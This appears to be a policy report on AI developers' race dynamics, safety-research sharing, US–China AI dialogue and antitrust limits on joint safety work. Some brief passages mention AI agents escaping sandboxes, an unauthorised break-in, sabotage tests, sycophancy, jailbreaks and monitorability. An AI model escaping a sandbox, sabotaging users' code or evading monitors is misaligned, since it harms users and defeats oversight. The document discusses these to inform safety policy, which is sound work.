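If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With e = 1 and µ = 1.5, this is 25% for two teams and 70% for five. For two teams, the formulas give 50% if each team knows only its own capability and about 52% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

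Information about rivals' capability raises the risk of disaster because a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut corners on safety to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader 0.8 ahead accepts a 20% risk of disaster, and a leader 0.2 ahead accepts an 80% risk.

In this model, it is never more dangerous for teams to know nobody's capability, including their own, than to know some or all of them. But it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. If e and µ are both 0.5, the risk for two teams is about 78% when each knows only its own capability and 67% when both capabilities are public. A weak team that doesn't know its rival's capability may take large risks even if the rival is much weaker.

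This seems to count against OpenAI's publication of its perplexity figures, which give rivals some idea of how capable its models are. But OpenAI hopes the figures will help developers agree on limits, which teams in the race model cannot do. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest that coordination could let teams escape the race, and note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that coordination requires. Capability figures are therefore most dangerous when companies publish them without any agreement on how to respond.

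The model also assumes one finish line and one winner. Real developers keep releasing new systems and learn a good deal about one another from them, so they can't return to complete ignorance of their rivals. The model doesn't cover safety research that makes precautions easier for everyone to take, so it provides no argument against publishing such research.

### Five conditions for cooperation

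Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would make competing companies willing to invest properly in safety. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They identified five conditions, which fit the example with two developers:

- High trust: each developer is more confident that the other will publish.
- Shared upside: the gain of 2 when both publish is larger.
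- Low exposure: the loss of 2 from publishing alone is smaller.
- Low advantage: the gain of 4 from withholding while the rival publishes is smaller.
- Shared downside: the result when both withhold is worse than 0.

Trust alone doesn't solve the original problem, because a selfish developer that is certain its rival will publish regardless still does better by withholding. It has reason to publish only if it believes its own decision affects the rival's. Let r be the probability that the rival publishes if the developer does, and w the probability that the rival publishes if the developer doesn't. Publishing is worth 4r − 2 and withholding is worth 4w, so publishing is better only if r exceeds w by more than 0.5.

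Askell and colleagues think that close competition, such as that between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, makes cooperation harder because a company can gain more by cheating when a small advantage would put it ahead. They also doubt that being first is always so valuable, since later companies can learn from the leader's research without paying for it. This gives companies less reason to race, but it may also give the leader a reason to publish less.

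The American nuclear industry regulates itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. People generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme for regulating itself. One likely reason is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties, which reduce what a company gains by cheating. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would start without such an agreement.

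### Why a company might keep a result to itself

A company that publishes a safety method can lose its lead if the method also makes models more capable. Training from human feedback, which was key to the first AI assistants, can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more helpful to customers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of safety research that raises capability.

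Even research on testing can have this effect. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may ask it to "think step by step", which greatly improves its performance on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some developers have since built this instruction into their products. A company that publishes its best techniques for drawing out a model's abilities also shows rivals how to get more from their own models.

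Trade secrets also limit what developers share. A full description of a monitor that reads a model's internal activity may reveal how the company built the model, and a list of what the company filtered out of its training data reveals something about the data. A company can often publish its results without the method, but other researchers will then find the results harder to check. On some subjects, developers can share a standard and keep secret how they each meet it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common rules for protecting a model's parameters, with outside inspectors who could confirm a company's security without seeing the parameters.

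Some findings would also help attackers. A detailed test of whether a model can assist with a biological weapon may contain specialist knowledge about such weapons, and could help someone trying to build a dangerous model measure their progress. Secrecy is sensible here even if the company has no commercial interest in it. The company can still tell the affected developers privately and publish a less detailed account once they have fixed the problem.

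Withholding embarrassing results is harder to defend. Askell and colleagues note that unsafe products can damage a company's reputation, but that customers often can't judge how safe an AI system is. A company that reports that its model fails in 2% of tests may therefore look worse than a competitor that reports nothing. OpenAI attracted critical headlines when it disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. If all developers published results from the same test on the same day, honest reporting would do less damage to each developer's reputation.

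Outsiders cannot tell how often companies withhold results to avoid embarrassment, because a company can describe an embarrassing result as a trade secret or a security risk. An independent evaluator with access to the full result could check whether the stated reason was plausible without making the result public.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Developers can also exaggerate how much safety research they share by presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how easily this could happen. They collected 26 chat models' scores on about a dozen capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined each model's results into a single capability score, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation between models as possible,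 which was about 71%.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, where higher scores always meant greater safety, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, American students' scores on two similar mathematics tests, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of about 0.82.

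| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safety training | −0.31 |
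| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied, including TruthfulQA, were closely tied to general capability, so a company could improve its scores on them simply by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and on WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to weapons. A developer that only added computing power would therefore seem to be making its models safer if it reported only TruthfulQA, and more dangerous if it reported only WMDP.

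How a safety property is measured can matter as much as which property is studied. A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy in language models, because it also rewards a model for being right more often. Another measure, which isolates the error in the model's confidence, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy.

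However, these correlations are calculated across different models, so they can't show whether a particular safety method raises capability. If researchers apply a method to one model and its TruthfulQA score rises while its capability scores stay the same, they have made it more truthful without making it more capable. Ren and colleagues know that researchers can hold the model constant, but think a rule requiring this would be too easy to ignore. They want anyone who proposes a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability. A low correlation doesn't by itself show that a benchmark is good, since a meaningless test would have one too.

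The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and some of the correlations have probably changed as developers have adopted new training methods. Later research has applied similar reasoning to sabotage and monitorability. In the mutual tests of 2025, Anthropic adjusted its sabotage scores for how well each model did its main task. OpenAI's November 2026 study examined how monitorability changes as models become more capable.

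As in the hypothetical oversight project, a company could also decide whether to publish a new safety method by checking whether the method makes its own model better at ordinary work. If it doesn't, the company has a much weaker commercial reason to withhold it. The company would still have to consider whether the method would make a rival's models cheaper to build or run.

### Cooperation between rival states

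Governments have similar concerns and also worry about military power. Bucknall and colleagues propose four questions to ask before geopolitical rivals study AI safety together. Could the research advance dangerous capabilities worldwide? Could it help the rival catch up or pull ahead? Could it reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in the electricity grid? Could it give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

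They apply these questions to four kinds of research. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, carry little risk on all four counts because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification research is also fairly low-risk. A verification method confirms a specific claim, such as that a company trained a model on a particular dataset, without having to reveal anything else about the model. A rival could sabotage the method to hide its own cheating, but both sides could develop it in public and pay outsiders to find flaws.

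Cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations is harder. Researchers could use a jointly owned computing cluster to build dangerous systems, and joint tests of cyber capabilities could reveal what each country knows about attacks. Bucknall and colleagues still think countries can cooperate, for example by sharing general testing software or working together on tests for bias and false statements.

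These ratings are the researchers' judgements of the risks of cooperation, and they don't estimate its benefits. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little new knowledge, so a government that chose only the safest subjects might learn very little. A common protocol can still do a lot of good if it gets people to use what they already know.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidental war, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. In AI, researchers in the United States and China already collaborate more than researchers in any other two countries. China became the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers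 in 2017, although most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author.

The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus, by Song and colleagues, uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for research that developers would share widely out of self-interest. It compares this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety. Its examples include thresholds for unacceptable risk, risk-management standards, some verification mechanisms and risk evaluations. It cites Bucknall and colleagues in support, but they consider evaluations one of the harder subjects to cooperate on, so the type of evaluation matters a great deal.

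In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that sharing often benefits every party with little or no loss of competitive advantage, at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. In terms of the example, they think a company that publishes often loses less than 1 unit of lead. If they are right, companies that withhold such research are being overcautious or haven't made the effort to publish it, and persuasion may be enough to get them to share it. But the exception for intellectual property could be large, because developers keep much of how they train their models secret.

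### The US–China dialogue of 2026

The United States and China held their first government dialogue dedicated to AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November.

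The two governments described the plan similarly. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry also announced talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. It didn't fully adopt Trump's term "super intelligence", but said it respected the American wording. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no date for opening the channel and did not specify which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share.

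Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the US and Chinese governments to notify each other of incidents but not to cooperate on technology. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably need technical staff to run the channel.

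Agreeing on that threshold could be difficult. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would have met Triolo's standard if it had happened across the border, but probably not Chan's, since it did minimal economic damage. It was still a valuable warning to anyone running similar tests.

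*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an 11 November report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries now had an AI dialogue. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and said they were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. These were still mostly plans, and neither government appears to have announced any joint research.

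The plans fit Bucknall and colleagues' criteria fairly well. Governments can agree on what counts as an incident without sharing secrets, and can compare general testing procedures without exchanging models or detailed tests for weapons. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. He still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence, which could help create the trust that later cooperation would need.

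### Which research is easiest to share

The table rates types of research by how much they could improve safety, how much they could help a rival's capabilities, and how easily competitors could share them. The leakage ratings for protocols, verification, testing software and weapons-related tests follow Bucknall and colleagues. The other entries are rough judgements.

| Type of research | Possible safety gain | Capability leakage | Ease of sharing |
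|---|---|---|---|
| Incident definitions and safety protocols | Moderate, if developers follow them | Minimal | Easy |
| Ways to verify claims about models and computing power | High, once there is an agreement to verify | Minimal | Fairly easy if rivals develop them openly |
| Software for running evaluations | Moderate | Minimal to moderate | Easy |
| Tests for bias and sycophancy | Moderate | Low | Easy |
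| Tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks | High | Minimal to moderate | Hard, because they may reveal sensitive knowledge |
| Reports of failures in a company's own models | High | Usually low | Hard for one company alone, easier if all publish together |
| Monitors that read a model's internal activity | High, if they work on other models | Uncertain | Hard if they reveal the model's design |
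| New methods of training from human feedback | High for everyday behaviour | High | Hard while the method gives a commercial advantage |

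## Does competition law allow rivals to work together on safety?

Competition law (antitrust law, in American usage) restricts what rival developers may agree to do together. In both the United States and the European Union, it leaves a lot of room for joint safety research but very little for an agreement to delay a product.

### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans every "contract", "combination" or "conspiracy" in restraint of trade. The offence requires an agreement, so a developer that independently postpones its own model doesn't break this rule, even if its rivals see the delay and separately decide to wait.

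*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains how American courts judge agreements between competitors. If the companies fixed prices, divided up a market or restricted output, a court will normally condemn the agreement *per se*, meaning without asking whether it did any harm. For most other agreements, the court applies the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. The plaintiff typically has to show harm to competition first. The companies can then answer with a benefit, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit.

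Rivals will find it hard to defend an agreement by arguing that it improves safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because companies can't use the rule of reason to argue that competition itself is the problem. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all.

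The case is a serious problem for AI developers because their main argument for slowing down together, that competition pushes each of them to cut corners, is much the same as the engineers' argument. Developers have a better defence if their cooperation produces something that customers want and no company could make alone, such as a test that lets a hospital compare four companies' models.

In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production, technical development or investment. Such an agreement can still be lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and doesn't eliminate it in a substantial part of the market. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), discussing pricing software,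 notes that European enforcers can act against concerted practices or exchanges of information without proving a formal agreement.

Companies face legal risk from private plaintiffs as well as governments. In the United States, customers can sue for three times their losses. Suppose ten million subscribers pay $20 a month, and an illegal agreement makes the service worth 10% less to them for three months. Each subscriber would lose $6, for a total of $60 million, and the companies would owe $180 million. European claims can also be large. In 2020 the European Commission fined several buyers of ethylene €260 million for coordinating their price negotiations, and by mid-2026 sellers were reportedly claiming more than €10 billion in damages, according to Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry*.

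### Special rules for joint research

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and broadened in 1993, reduces these risks for companies that do research together. Courts must judge a contract for a joint research venture by the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal competition law, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. In the subscription example, that would be $60 million if the Act covered the agreement.

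The Act defines a joint venture broadly, including experiments, the testing of models and prototypes, and the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks the definition would probably cover rivals that design red-teaming protocols together or exchange benchmarks for measuring a model's robustness. Organisations that develop standards get similar protection for that work, which could help the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

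But the Act excludes agreements that restrict how a partner markets or provides its products. It also excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing that the research doesn't reasonably require. Two developers could therefore study hidden reasoning together under the Act, but it would not protect a promise not to release their models until the study was finished.

The EU's counterpart is Commission Regulation 2023/1066, which exempts certain research and development agreements from the ban in Article 101. According to its recitals, joint research is most likely to bring progress if the partners contribute complementary skills, assets or activities. Competitors qualify only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25%, which the largest AI developers might well exceed. All the partners must have access to the final results, and they may not stop one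 another from doing independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the project ends. An agreement outside the regulation can still be legal if the companies show that it meets the general conditions in Article 101.

### From a common test to a common delay

Felstead examines four dangers in cooperation between AI developers: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing markets, and exchanging commercially sensitive information. He thinks testing each other's models, sharing incident reports, and building models together are unlikely to raise serious concerns. An agreement to pause development is much riskier.

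Publishing a common test is the least legally risky way for rivals to work together. Suppose several developers publish a test of whether a model sabotages its users' code. Anyone can run it, and each company remains free to release a model that does badly, so the test restricts nobody's output. A regulator would want to know who designed the test, whether smaller rivals could comment on it, and what happens to a model that fails. If the developers persuaded cloud companies to refuse any model that failed, passing the test would become a condition for entering the market, and a badly designed test could keep out a competitor whose model is safe.

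Exchanging incident reports carries slightly more risk. The Justice Department and the FTC said in a 2014 policy statement that companies could share technical information about cyber threats with little fear of prosecution if they designed the exchange properly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, treats the statement as a useful model for AI incidents because the statement covers threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, customers or strategic plans.

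Whether competition law allows rivals to share incident reports would depend heavily on what the reports contain. If a company tells a rival how an agent escaped from its sandbox, the rival can repair its own sandbox. If the company adds that the escape has delayed its next launch until March, the rival learns nothing more about safety but can time its own launch to take advantage of the delay. A regulator would also ask whether the reports went to security staff or to product managers, and whether developers outside the group received the warnings.

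Companies that pool unpublished safety research run a greater risk of breaking competition law, because the research can reveal their upcoming products. If Anthropic lent OpenAI an unreleased model to test a new monitor, OpenAI's researchers would learn how capable the model was and might guess its release date. A regulator would look for a contract with a defined subject and end date, limits on who sees sensitive material, and freedom for each company to continue its own research.

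The number of independent research efforts would matter too. In their 2000 guidelines, the US agencies generally presumed joint research to be lawful if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Felstead doubts that this rule would help frontier developers, presumably because there are so few.

Partners would also need to divide the work carefully. If one company studied interpretability and another scalable oversight, each could still sell whatever it liked. In Felstead's example of an unlawful division, one developer agrees to serve only businesses and another only consumers. A promise not to study the reliability of AI agents would be harder to judge, since that research improves safety but also makes agents easier to sell.

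An agreement to delay a model is the riskiest case. If two leading developers agreed not to release stronger models before July, customers would have to wait for both, and a court might well condemn the agreement *per se* as a restriction of output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that critics could also say such an agreement slows innovation.

The developers could ask the court to apply the rule of reason instead. The Supreme Court applied it in a 1984 case about televised college football, because rival teams have to agree on some rules to play any games. The college sports association still lost. AI developers would find this argument harder to make, since each can release a model without its rivals' agreement.

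Much depends on how the delay comes about. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers pause work on models that fail tests for dangerous capabilities, and on similar models at other companies. Felstead assesses four versions of their scheme:

- Each company pauses by its own choice, under public pressure. This raises little concern, because there is no agreement.
- The companies sign a contract to pause. This creates a considerable risk of *per se* condemnation.
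- Each company promises a shared independent auditor that it will pause if any company's model fails. This may still look like a coordinated restriction, but objective tests would give the companies an argument for the rule of reason.
- A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

A regulator reviewing an agreed delay would therefore want to know what triggers it, who decides whether the trigger has been met, which models it covers and when it ends. Companies could more easily defend holding back one model until it passes a named test than delaying all new models for six months. They would also need to explain why each company couldn't decide on its own.

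OpenAI's charter has long included a promise of this kind. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI has committed to stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but would presumably need the rival's consent to assist it. The two companies might then have an agreement that restricts output, depending on its terms.

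### How the government could reduce the risk

Felstead thinks new legislation would give companies the most durable protection, but that gridlock in Congress makes it hard to pass. One option is to amend the research act to cover pauses in response to specific risks, with a transparent process, a time limit and some form of review. Another is an exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models. Congress created a similar exemption for cyber threats in 2015, and Felstead supports a version for AI drafted by the Law Reform Institute.

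The agencies could act faster by issuing guidance. They withdrew their guidelines from 2000 in December 2024, and Felstead wants new ones with an explicit safe harbour for AI safety research. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter AI Central, the agencies sought public comments on a replacement from February to May 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted that they were still working on it in July.

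A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a specific plan. The department may answer that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favourable answer states only the department's present intention and doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. Felstead suspects that developers have avoided the procedure because a noncommittal answer could leave them more uncertain than before. A favourable letter would probably be enough reassurance for a joint test or a research project. Companies agreeing to a delay would need stronger reassurance, which only legislation would reliably provide.

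### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, safety discussions between developers. He has also asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed three days later. He said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared the work to how airlines cooperate on safety. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*, he says that industry standards complement mandatory federal safeguards rather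 than replace them.

Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because they want to do different things. Lehane was defending talks about safety and voluntary standards, which the law generally allows. Amodei also wants companies to agree to limit the rate of progress, which is much closer to restricting output. A waiver for "conversations" would probably not cover such an agreement.

US FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI, and that any frontier developer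 that wanted a meeting would get one. None had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

That changed within weeks. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. It would let them slow development together, which goes well beyond a narrow waiver for conversations.

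Lawyers outside the government mostly thought existing law was adequate for joint safety work. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, argued that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance, including prompt business review letters. One thought regulation in advance would be better, because the major developers had already shown they lack the incentive to keep AI safe.

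Neither the Justice Department nor the FTC appears to have issued guidance on joint AI safety work by 3 December. The Justice Department published AI guidance that day, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes a memo on how prosecutors will judge a company's controls over its own AI, and mentions nothing about cooperation between rivals. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios described the investigation as one about AI safety and reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so Amodei's later proposal can't have prompted it. The FTC could still ask about cooperation, but Axios's account gives no reason to think that cooperation is the target.

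Private plaintiffs moved faster than the regulators. On 18 September, four subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of paying customers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, mainly on 12 September, when the leaders of the other three companies publicly endorsed an essay by Anthropic's Amodei. They also cite the July statement signed by employees of several developers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

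The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Nor do they object to companies asking the government for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes. Their case therefore depends on whether the leaders' posts amounted to a commitment. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", which sounds more like an opinion than a promise to delay a model. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend and gives each company's lawyers a reason to discourage further meetings.

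### Would cooperation protect the largest companies?

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, thinks the exemption would help the biggest companies keep out smaller ones. In a blog post quoted by The Indian Express, he called Amodei's plan the "latest in a string of recent efforts by Silicon Valley incumbents" to shape regulation. He objects to letting a small group of companies with similar commercial interests write the rules while shielded by an antitrust waiver. Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies share his worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

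This could happen even if the large companies meant well. If they agreed that every new model needs an audit costing $5 million, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.01% of it on one audit, while a company with $50 million would spend 10%. AI Central points out that the companies that set a safety threshold can also influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. Gomez has his own commercial interest in this, but Cohere signed the Paris Call in November, so it evidently doesn't oppose every joint commitment on safety.

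One answer is open membership, which would let smaller companies object to unnecessary costs while the standards are being written. Those companies might still be outvoted, and few could spare as many people to draft technical rules as Google can.

Public standards would also help. If the drafters had to publish each proposed threshold with the evidence for it, outsiders could show when a requirement tracks a company's size more closely than danger. Some tests for weapons-related knowledge would have to stay secret, but a government institute could hold those and apply them equally to every developer.

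Government supervision is the most important safeguard, because officials could reject a rule that excludes competitors and hear appeals from companies that fail an audit. It would also solve much of the legal problem, since companies can follow a legal requirement without an agreement among themselves. But officials can come to depend on the largest companies for expertise, and the proposed standards body would start without any supervision.

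The objection applies less to some kinds of cooperation than to others. A published test or a widely shared incident report mostly helps smaller developers, who lack the resources to produce as many themselves. A delay would give companies like Cohere time to catch up if only the leading developers slowed down, but a limit on how fast every company may advance would tend to keep the leaders in front.
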